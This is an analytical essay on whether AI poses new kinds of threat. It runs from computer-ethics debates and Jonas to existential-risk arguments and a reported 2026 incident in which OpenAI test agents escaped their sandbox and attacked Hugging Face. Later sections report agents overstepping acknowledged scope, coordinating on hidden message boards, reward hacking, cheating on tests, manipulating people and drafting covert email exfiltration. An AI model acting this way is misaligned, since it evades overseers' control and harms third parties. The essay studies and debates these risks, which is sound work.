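Philosophers had a similar argument in the 1980s and 1990s about whether computers raised new moral problems, and they also found it hard to decide what counts as new.

James Moor wrote in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers typically cause moral problems by creating a "policy vacuum". They let people do things for which no rules exist, or for which the existing rules seem inadequate. Often people also lack the right concepts. For example, lawmakers could not decide how to protect computer programs until they had decided what a program was. If it was the expression of an idea, copyright might cover it, and if it was a process, patents might. Stealing a computer from an office raises no such problem, because people already know how to judge burglary.

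Moor thought computers were special because people can adapt them to any activity that they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps. He did not think they were special for being fast, or for being cheap and plentiful, as pencils are too.

Two of Moor's examples nevertheless involve a change in degree that crossed a threshold. In the 1984 US presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner and announced the result while people in more than half the states were still voting. Once projections came out before the polls closed, they were more than a convenience, because they could affect who bothered to vote. Moor thought this forced people to ask what a fair election is.

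His other example is the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which took over a thousand hours of computer time. A person could check any particular part of the calculation, but nobody could check all of it, so mathematicians had to decide whether to trust the proof.

Walter Maner (1996), in *The Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, went further than Moor and argued that some moral problems would not exist without computers. People normally deal with an unfamiliar problem by comparing it with a familiar one, but he thought that for some computer problems no other machine offered a satisfactory comparison, and he used this as his evidence.

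His revised version, *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, includes the case of a hospital computer in Washington that counted the days since 1 January 1900. It could store numbers only up to 32,767 for this count. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768 and the whole system broke down. When a car's odometer runs out of digits, it goes back to zero without affecting the brakes.

This is a good example of one more day making all the difference, but a weaker example of a new moral problem. Although the failure was unusual, the duty to test a hospital's equipment properly was an ordinary one.

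Maner also imagined a programmer who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts, which comes to $6,000 a year. The theft is profitable only because moving half a cent costs the programmer far less than half a cent, an extreme case of the falling cost of an attack. Maner thought this was close to a new kind of stealing, since no victim loses anything they would care about. Moor had discussed a similar theft, in which a programmer kept the fractions of a cent left over when a bank rounded its interest payments, and called it ordinary stealing.

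Moor seems right about the crime, since the $6,000 belongs to other people. But banks usually learn of a theft when a customer complains, and nobody complains about half a cent. So this defence fails, even though the old moral judgement still applies. Moor himself thought such thefts raised the question of how best to detect and prevent them.

Deborah Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, proposed a compromise. She described the moral problems of computing as new species of traditional ones. They always involve familiar matters such as privacy, property and harm, but with some new feature that makes the usual rules hard to apply. She also separated what computers make possible, such as launching a computer virus, from what they make easier, such as recording every sale in a shop, which was slow and expensive by hand. Johnson added that guns, aircraft and electricity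 had also given people new abilities.

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, were not satisfied with either side. They judged that none of Maner's cases was uncontroversially unique. They also thought Johnson's comparison with species hid the disagreement without settling it, because a new species can differ slightly or drastically from its ancestors. In their view, computer problems are not unique but are new enough to require changes in moral theory.

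Others found the question unclear. *Foundational issues in information ethics* notes that writers who call computer ethics unique mean several different things by it. According to course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand college, the philosopher Herman Tavani objected that even if a technology has unique features, it doesn't follow that any of the moral problems it causes are unique.

Tavani's objection also applies to AI. Anyone who thinks AI's opacity creates a new threat has to show how it changes either the harm or what people can do about the harm.

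Johnson became less interested in novelty over time. In a later edition of her textbook, she and Miller point out that Moor's account fits any new technology. Urine tests for drugs, for example, left employers without clear rules. Johnson and Miller add that a focus on newness draws attention to a technology's arrival, although people may fill a policy vacuum badly or never fill it. Leaded petrol supports their point, since it did most of its harm in the decades after it stopped being new.

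Nobody clearly won this debate, because the answer depends on how broadly people define the old problems. Moor's practical test is more useful than the label, because it checks whether people can still use the existing rules to decide what to do.

### Did technology already change what people can do?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought a change in kind had happened long before today's AI. He set out the argument in an essay, *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), and again in "The Altered Nature of Human Action", the first chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979.

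Jonas began with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, which marvels at people who plough the earth and catch fish in nets. In the play, the earth never wears out and, as Jonas read it, the sea never runs short of fish. Since people could not permanently damage nature, ethics dealt only with how they treated one another. The effects that mattered were immediate and nearby, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for what happened much later.

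Jonas argued that modern technology had ended this. Its effects reach across the planet and far into the future, and some are irreversible. They also add up, so each generation acts in conditions that earlier ones never faced, and past experience stops being a reliable guide. CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, fit his description well. They were used in spray cans, and a can was the same object whether a thousand people used one or hundreds of millions did, but only the larger number was dangerous.

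Jonas concluded that people need a new moral rule: to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Immanuel Kant's rule was for each person to imagine everyone acting on the same principle, but Jonas wanted governments in particular to consider what actually happens when everyone's actions add up.

Jonas also believed that people's power to act had outgrown their power to predict the results, which is close to the claim that more complex technologies hide their dangers. He presented this as a general truth, but the record is mixed. For example, before physicists tested an atomic bomb, they asked whether it would ignite the air.

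That case also shows a problem with Jonas's call for caution. The Claremont Review of Books quotes him as saying that people must never gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. The physicists could show that a runaway fire was extremely unlikely, but they could hardly prove that the chance was exactly zero. Taken literally, his rule would have forbidden the test, and it gives no way to tell a remote possibility from a serious one.

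If Jonas was right, AI is a late example of a change that was complete by the 1970s. His argument supports the view that modern technology brought a new kind of danger, but not the view that AI in particular did.

### The nature and the character of war

Military writers have their own version of the distinction between degree and kind, which they trace to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. An essay from the Hoover Institution explains that war's nature never changes, because war is always political and violent and takes place within and between societies. Its character is the way people fight, which changes with technology, law and culture. On this view, AI can change the character of war to any degree without affecting its nature.

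The strategist Colin Gray put the point more strongly. Modern Diplomacy's *How Emerging Technologies Are Redefining the Future of Warfare* (2025) quotes his argument that if the nature of war changed, it would no longer be war. That makes it true by definition that war's nature cannot change, so no evidence could count against the claim. The claim is also much less reassuring than it sounds, because the atomic bomb left the nature of war unchanged even though it was a change in kind by three of the four tests.

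Some people still think AI makes the distinction harder to maintain. The French research institute Ifri (2026) describes a dispute between those who see AI as one more technique, like gunpowder or the tank, and those who emphasise the upheavals on recent battlefields. According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, the potential of AI and the idea of teaming people with machines have led many to doubt that war's nature is fixed, and apparently to believe that AI will replace generals. The Forge responds that war is still a human activity full of violence, chance and friction, which no algorithm can reliably predict.

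In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, raises a related worry about software that drafts battle plans. Gallitelli accepts that the software saves commanders time but warns them not to rely too heavily on its numbers. The warning is about generals who forget the nature of war, so it isn't evidence that the nature of war has changed.

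Speed is a better reason for doubt. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) raises the question of how humans will keep control of a war that machines fight faster than people can follow. A column in The Japan Times argues, in effect, that war will still be political because no algorithm can decide what a nation's war aims should be.

That may be true of the aims, but a war can start without any. Suppose two countries have automated defences that react to each other within seconds, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. They could exchange fire before either government had decided anything. Clausewitz defined war as force used to make an enemy do our will, and at first neither side would be trying to make the other do anything. Gray would presumably have to say that this exchange, though already killing people, wasn't yet war.

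This example is hypothetical, and there are reasons to be suspicious of grand claims in this field. A speaker on a podcast from War Room, a US Army War College publication, remarks that claiming AI is changing the nature of warfare can be useful to the person making the claim even without evidence. But the practical problem is the same whether or not we call this a change in the nature of warfare. If political control relies on leaders having time to think, weapons that get steadily faster will at some point remove that control.

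### Can familiar harms add up to a catastrophe?

An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writing about AI and existential risk describes a sudden disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive type and contrasts it with an accumulative type, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a permanent collapse.

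The standard example of the decisive type is a thought experiment about a machine far more intelligent than people, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes control of factories and power stations to make more paperclips, and it gets rid of humans because they might switch it off. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative type to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with an imaginary 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals have hijacked huge numbers of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People have already lost trust in the news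 and in one another, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Where it starts** | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| **How it spreads** | Quickly, through almost everything | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| **How it develops** | Fast and in one direction | A slow build-up with some recoveries, then a collapse |

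Similar reasoning applies to the repair backlog and to a whole society. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country needs three years to recover from a serious shock. If shocks come every five years, the country recovers fully before the next one. If they come every two years, each arrives before the country has recovered from the last, even though no single shock is worse than before.

In such a case, most of the sources and mechanisms could be familiar, but the worst outcome could still be on a different scale. A government that measured the marginal risk of one threat at a time might judge each addition small and never notice the total risk.

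One of two objections Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing a recovery. She replies that today's world is far more connected, so trouble in one place spreads everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This only partly answers the objection. The pandemic showed how fast a crisis can travel, but most economies recovered within a few years. Connections also carry help, such as vaccines and food from places that are coping better.

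The other objection is that the idea is useless for predicting or preventing anything, because nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that a realistic model has to be complicated because the world is. She wants researchers to run simulations and monitor society for signs that it is approaching a critical threshold.

But she doesn't say where the thresholds are. In the repair example, the trouble starts at 51 discoveries a week. Nobody has a comparable number for trust in government or for unemployment. Without such numbers, monitors would not know which reading should alarm them, and almost any run of bad news would seem to fit the theory.

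According to the theory, a modest disturbance could bring down a society that is already fragile. But the attack in her scenario blacks out much of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario therefore shows how harms could make one another worse, but not that the slow build-up would be what turned a disaster into a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh is more convincing when she criticises the habit of treating everyday harms and existential risks as separate subjects. Even if fraud, lost jobs and distrust never bring down a civilisation by themselves, they could leave people less able to work together against a sudden danger, including an out-of-control AI system.

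## Can an AI system itself be the source of a threat?

Fraudsters, hackers and governments choose whom to attack, with or without AI, so the best argument that AI is a new kind of threat concerns harm that no person chose. Ordinary accidents, such as boiler explosions, also cause such harm. But unlike a boiler, an AI agent can try different ways to get around a safeguard or any other obstacle to its goal, and one of those ways may hurt somebody.

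### Four premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the best-known version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It rests on four premises:

1. AI systems pursue goals.
2. Training does not fix those goals exactly.
3. Many different goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference.
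4. If a system is more capable than people, they may get no second attempt after a failure.

If all four hold, a capable enough system with a slightly wrong goal could take what people need to live and prevent them from stopping it, even though its developers intended neither.

A system can pursue a goal in this sense without wishing for anything. A chess engine has no feelings about winning, but it answers each move with one that makes winning more likely. AI agents do something similar with a much wider range of tasks, though perhaps not very consistently. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers split models' errors into two parts. The standard formula is:

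average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its average squared error is 100. A model that answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half has no bias, but a variance of 400. The first model is always wrong in the same direction, as a system with a wrong goal would be, while the second model's errors have no consistent direction.

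The Anthropic researchers found that errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. They therefore expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne accepts the measurements but not the conclusion, because the method works only when the right answer is known, as in tests but not in open-ended work. Industrial accidents can also be very large, so scattered errors are only mildly comforting.

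The second premise has the most evidence, including reward hacking and emergent misalignment. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the blogger thezvi, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%. If attempts were independent, a model with the higher rate would have a 74% chance (1 − 0.874¹⁰) of trying to cheat at least once in ten tests.

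Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* argues that AI agents learn these behaviors from the imperfect scores developers use in training, such as user approval and the rate of completed tasks. It finds no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if developers trained and monitored them better. On that view, the second premise is true of today's models but needn't be true of later ones.

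Philosophers call the third premise instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a task if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that somebody switches it off first. Its overall chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Preventing the shutdown would raise that to 90%, whatever the task. Training that rewards finished tasks could therefore favour agents that avoid interference.

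The arithmetic shows what would help an agent, but the evidence on what agents actually do is mixed. Agents built on ROME, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission, according to Hindustan Times. But CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that some of OpenAI's agents pressed others to accept what they called "permadeath" for the good of the "collective". That is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, but it fits instrumental convergence better than it first appears, because one copy can stop while others continue the work.

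In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay with Nobel Suhendra, Archer argues that the premises contradict one another because they describe a system intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to see when an instruction has become absurd. A truly general intelligence would question the instruction. Archer thinks language models can't do this because they only extend a story that somebody else has started.

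But a system can represent a limit correctly and still cross it. During the July attack, one OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" (quoted in Social Europe). It then justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same. Even if Archer is right that today's models can't question their instructions, a model that is very good at finding ways to reach a goal is hardly safer because it is poor at questioning the goal. Archer accepts that the risks are real and objects mainly to calling them rogue AI.

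The fourth premise would rule out learning from each failure, which is how airliners became safe after crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets only one try with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because a failure would leave nobody able to investigate it.

How much warning society gets depends on how abruptly the danger grows. Suppose today's worst AI accident does $1 million of damage and society could not recover from one that did $1 trillion. If each generation of AI can do twice as much damage as the last, there are 19 generations of warnings in between, but only one if each can do a thousand times as much.

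### Ten differences from nuclear weapons

In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list ten ways in which nuclear weapons are easier to manage than superintelligent AI would be. They are writing about a future system, so the table shows whether each difference applies to current AI.

| What they say about nuclear weapons | Is AI different now? | What sort of difference is it? |
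|---|---|---|
| They are not smarter than humanity | Only at some tasks; the rest is a forecast | Kind |
| They do not copy themselves | Copying a model is easy, but a model that spreads and survives without human help is mostly a forecast | Kind |
| They do not improve themselves | AI helps with AI research; improvement without people is a forecast | Kind |
| Most nuclear wars would leave survivors | Forecast | Kind, if extinction is a real possibility |
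| Investors are not multiplying the stockpile tenfold every year | Yes, in that private companies are expanding AI very quickly | Degree |
| Engineers can calculate their effects in advance | Yes, though less sharply than the list suggests | Degree |
| They do not make plans | Yes for planning; refusing human ownership is a forecast | Kind |
| Nearly everyone agrees that they kill people | Yes | A fact about people |
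| They are hard to make and to copy | Yes for copying; training a leading model is still hard | Degree |
| World leaders work hard to prevent their use | Yes, though more politicians now take AI risk seriously | A fact about people |

Planning is the only difference between AI and earlier technologies that is clearly both present today and a difference in kind. An AI system can look for another way to reach its goal when it is blocked, which a warhead cannot do. The conclusion that AI is a new kind of threat rests mostly on forecasts about superior intelligence and extinction, which nobody can check against current systems.

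The differences in public attitudes would make any threat worse, but they don't make AI a new kind of threat. Those attitudes can also change quickly. More than 125 British lawmakers now back a campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

Yudkowsky and Soares slightly overstate how well nuclear engineers could predict what their designs would do, as the Castle Bravo test shows. Still, the bomb's designers predicted its yield to within a factor of three, and AI developers have no comparable formula for predicting what a model will do.

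The list also mainly covers what makes AI harder to manage. Yudkowsky and Soares mention two possible advantages. AI might help solve the problem, and developers could in principle choose how a system thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. They expect little from either, because a system would already have to be very capable and trustworthy to help, and nobody understands AI well enough to design its thinking. They leave out a plainer advantage. An AI system built for office work would have to go badly wrong to do the kind of harm that a bomb does when it destroys a city as intended.

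Comparisons with past technologies can mislead in either direction. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University said in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that such comparisons give people a false sense of security about AI. She also said the top experts would give five different answers on whether anyone can make AI reliably follow human intentions. We can't tell which of them is right by listing how AI differs from the bomb.

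### The normal technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the picture of AI on which the argument depends. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that both hopeful and fearful visions of AI treat it as "akin to a separate species". They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, which also depends on its surroundings, such as which accounts it can open and which machines it can operate. People control those surroundings. A model that could in principle run a power station can't do so until somebody connects it to one.

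"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that commercial pressure will prevent many accidents, because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes to be worth using. On misalignment, it argues that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. A system liable to seize factories when asked for paperclips would already have mishandled simpler requests, so nobody would have given it more responsibility.

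Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment speculative, by which they meant that nobody yet knows whether the danger exists at all, not simply that it is unlikely. They compared it to an asteroid whose path astronomers have measured only roughly. The asteroid is either going to hit the Earth or not, and better measurements will settle the matter. Nuclear war is different, because everyone knows it is possible and the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet.

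Critics reply that AI is more like nuclear war, because the outcome depends on many choices about how to build and use it. Both comparisons fit part of the problem. Researchers can discover whether a training method produces dangerous goals, but a company decides whether to then give the model access to a bank's computers.

A more serious weakness in the commercial argument is that AI can be dangerous long before it is reliable enough to be useful. Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?* credits this point to a Financial Times column by John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor. AI has to succeed nearly every time to replace a worker, but it needs only a reasonable chance of success at tasks such as hacking to be dangerous.

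An AI system can be too unreliable for long jobs and still be dangerous. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step job without a mistake. But an intruder whose attempts fail 99% of the time has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 300 independent attempts. The market rejects unreliable workers, but this doesn't protect anyone from unreliable intruders.

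Competition can also push developers to use a model before they can control it. The idea that AI must first prove itself in minor matters assumes that these trials are harmless.

### One attack, several readings

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Few people dispute that this happened, but there is disagreement about what it means.

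Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the attack as a warning about losing control of AI. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that OpenAI also lost control of much of its own computing infrastructure to the agents, and that similar events could easily happen in financial markets. He asks how people can keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. Toner describes the attack as the first that AI conceived, designed and executed.

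The scale of the agents' activity supports this reading. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had six days' access to limited OpenAI records. According to CBS News, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The records did not cover the period of the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, so Russell's most worrying example rests on OpenAI's account.

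In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the AI critic Marcus found some small comfort in the fact that the system had not set itself a high-level goal and was only trying to cheat on a test. That counts against the agents having ambitions of their own, but the argument from premises requires only a modest goal and a harmful way of reaching it.

Others see the Hugging Face breach as ordinary negligence. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in late May the company saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation continue. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives they were worried about poor monitoring, and that the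 executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) says the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concluded that the attack was chiefly a human failure. Townhall, a conservative site, uses the finding to argue against more regulation. It also says that engineers recognised what the model was doing and chose not to intervene, and that the supposed army of 1,200 was one model run 1,200 times. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, also blames management, though the company sells protection against attacks.

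People who want more regulation often agree with Townhall about the cause. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect managers' decisions may end up making the company's defence for it. Common Dreams reports in *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blames the faulty rewards in a task that OpenAI had given the models. The lawyer Petra Molnar told The Indian Express that companies call their systems autonomous when the harm is spectacular, but call them mere tools when it is mundane and somebody might sue.

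OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned strategies had driven it. That account may suit OpenAI, since misalignment sounds less avoidable than carelessness. But it also fits the British test results, in which models from more than one company cheated.

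The evidence of negligence is strong, so this danger belongs partly in the ignored category. But negligence explains who is to blame better than it explains where the threat comes from. If a keeper leaves a gate open and a tiger kills a visitor, the keeper is responsible, but the tiger is still the source of the danger. A crowbar behind the same open gate would not have killed anyone, because it cannot act on its own.

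The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson thinks the language around the attack has misled people. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, she criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing about agent "civilizations", agents that "sacrificed" themselves, and the frustration they "felt". There is no evidence that they felt anything, and OpenAI's investigation found a more mundane explanation in reward hacking and extreme persistence. Patel answered that he saw no point in avoiding words like "intention" when the behaviour is hard to understand without them.

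Olson is right that such words can assume a conclusion without arguing for it, and that they distract from the company's failures. Her best comparison is with a virus, which can do complex, coordinated damage to a body without wanting to. But this also shows that something can be a source of harm without intending it. If "threat" required an intention, her argument would show that AI agents can't be threats, but the definition used here doesn't require one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical at the outset but reaches a similar position. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without it.

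The Next Web reports that many security practitioners were more struck by the agents' persistence than by their skill. The agents took 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute, and most failed. They mostly used methods that a capable human team would use. Kyle Ryan of the security company Pensar called the result "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Hugging Face's software had detected the activity, but its alert was not urgent enough to get a person to respond in time.

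Comments by Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University show that these readings are compatible, since an intruder can be unusually autonomous and still exploit weak security. He told the Associated Press that the attack involved "the highest level of autonomy" yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation, according to SFist's *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (2026). After OpenAI revealed that the agents had also reached four outside accounts, he said of those break-ins that somebody had more or less left the front door open.

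On this reading, AI increased the amount of hacking but didn't change its nature. It kept going when a person would have got bored or tired. That increase can still defeat a defence that relies on people to read alarms. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits said the hard part may now be picking out the real attack from the noise.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position. They admitted three mistakes:

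- They had concentrated on the risks of AI in widespread use and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.
- They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
- They had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly models could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

The second admission matters most for their theory, because they had argued that people control an AI system's surroundings, and in July the people in charge of those surroundings did a poor job. They now accept that controlling agents is an unsolved problem that will get harder as the agents improve, though they say known methods would have prevented this attack.

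They still think the incidents support continuity, the idea that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. The public also reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. As The Indian Express summarises their case, the agents were still working on tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents had persistent goals of their own.

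This reading of July is reasonable, and it bears on the fourth premise because a run of small failures gives people more than one attempt. But the evidence is biased, as it is in histories of asbestos and CFCs. People can count only the incidents they notice, and the agents they notice are the ones that hide badly. CBS News reports that OpenAI's agents started another message board on an obscure German wiki in May, and that outside researchers found its roughly 18,000 messages months later. Nobody had stopped the agents, although the wiki was public.

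The incident count is only weak evidence of a trend. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. That is an 8% increase, and people were probably more likely to report such incidents after the news from Hugging Face. A count also gives trivial and serious incidents the same weight.

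The problem extended beyond OpenAI. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its staff had mistakenly connected models under test to the internet. Hindustan Times reports that in one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. This looks more like the model mistaking the business for its target than trying to get around a rule.

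A finding from the UK AI Security Institute in August is harder to explain that way. The institute recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering (manipulating people) to reach their goals, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the other two.

In one later case, a safeguard may have caused the problem. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected, without being sure, that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection. If so, the case fits Perrow's view that safety devices can create new kinds of accident.

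### How new is the threat?

In a September 2026 report on AI risks, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times. By this definition, people temporarily lost control in July. OpenAI's staff failed to direct the agents to the intended task or constrain them to the test environment. It is less clear whether they could have stopped the agents sooner, because the staff who saw the warning signs let the test continue. Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI contacted it (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

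The mechanism of the July attack was mostly old. Coordination among hundreds of copies of a model was less familiar, but criminals have long used networks of hijacked computers that act together.

People disagree most about the source of the threat. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute rejects the idea of rogue models, saying that AI simply does what people programmed it to do. That is true in that OpenAI built the agents and set the task. But developers do not write a model's rules line by line, and no OpenAI employee selected Hugging Face as a target. The source was a company, which is nothing new, if "source" means whoever is responsible, and an AI system if it means whatever picked the harmful action.

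The second meaning matters in practice to defenders. A company normally asks who might want to attack it, but nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. The calculation of marginal risk also changes. It usually subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI, but this attack would not have happened without the agents, so there is nothing to subtract.

The July attack did limited damage. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, but such a disaster would still be on a familiar scale. The worst outcome would far exceed that scale only if the forecast of a system that people can't outwit or switch off came true. The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good, the evidence for the third is mixed, and the fourth depends on systems that don't exist yet.

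Existing defences partly work. Tighter limits on what the agents could reach and somebody willing to stop the test would probably have prevented the July attack. Deterrence works less well, because the threat of prison doesn't affect a model, although the threat of a lawsuit may strongly affect its owner. People still disagree about whether defences can keep pace as agents improve. The July attack doesn't settle this, because the agents got past weak controls. Yudkowsky and Soares would have much better evidence for their view if agents broke out of strong controls, as would Narayanan and Kapoor if increasingly capable agents failed to do so for several years.

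## Does the answer change what governments should do?

A government that thinks AI only enlarges known threats can mostly do more of what it already does, such as prosecuting fraud, getting software repaired faster and helping hospitals recover from attacks. It can also reasonably wait for evidence, because it will learn from early incidents which defences are weak. But waiting is a bad plan if the first serious incident does irreversible damage.

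Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion, and a government can pay for it now or wait until after a first incident. If there is a 50% chance of an incident that does $5 billion of damage, waiting costs 0.5 × (5 + 10), or $7.5 billion on average, which is cheaper than acting now. If there is a 5% chance of an incident that does $1,000 billion of damage, waiting costs 0.05 × (1,000 + 10), or $50.5 billion. Acting first is cheaper whenever

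p > C / (L + C)

where p is the chance of the incident, C is the cost of the measure and L is the loss. For the larger incident, that means any chance above about 1%.

Whether the threat is new does not affect this calculation. People have long feared an engineered epidemic, and the first one could be bad enough to justify acting early. However, the formula assumes that the measure works, and nobody knows p for most of AI's dangers. The formula can also be used to justify almost any precaution by making L large enough.

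### How far should governments go?

In May 2026 Derek Thompson argued about this in public with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Thompson worries about what happens if AI starts to improve itself. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that it would start to do so by 2028.

In their reply on the Knight First Amendment Institute site, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute Thompson's conclusion that risks unknown even to developers may justify giving the government extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous.

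They complain that he never says exactly which restrictions he wants, and admit that the measures they criticise come from their own thinking about what his position would require. They give extraordinary action three marks:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, not harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who did not cause the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
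- It bypasses normal procedure, for example through an emergency declaration.

An action can be extraordinary without all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

The test gives different results for different threats. If a criminal uses a model to write ransomware, a restriction on the developer falls on somebody who didn't commit the crime. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI itself was testing them. A law on how companies must contain models during testing would restrict the kind of company that caused the harm, after the harm had happened, and a legislature could pass it in the usual way, so it would hardly be extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Their reply appeared two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack and deals mainly with misuse, so it is a weaker argument against rules for developers' own experiments.

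### Uranium and software

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous technology out of most people's hands. For nuclear weapons, it has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. Its basic techniques are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor say rivals, especially other states, can match the best models within months.

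A government that tried anyway would have to restrict open models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. It might also have to license each release or control where researchers could travel. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop. They also point out that a single discovery making models much cheaper to train could defeat the whole system.

Instead, they prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, this means using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, as well as technology companies. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

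They argue that computer security has already adapted to one such shock. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found far more flaws than people could. Although anyone can download them, they came to be used mainly for defense. This is encouraging, but a fuzzer doesn't plan a break-in after finding a flaw, as the agents did in July.

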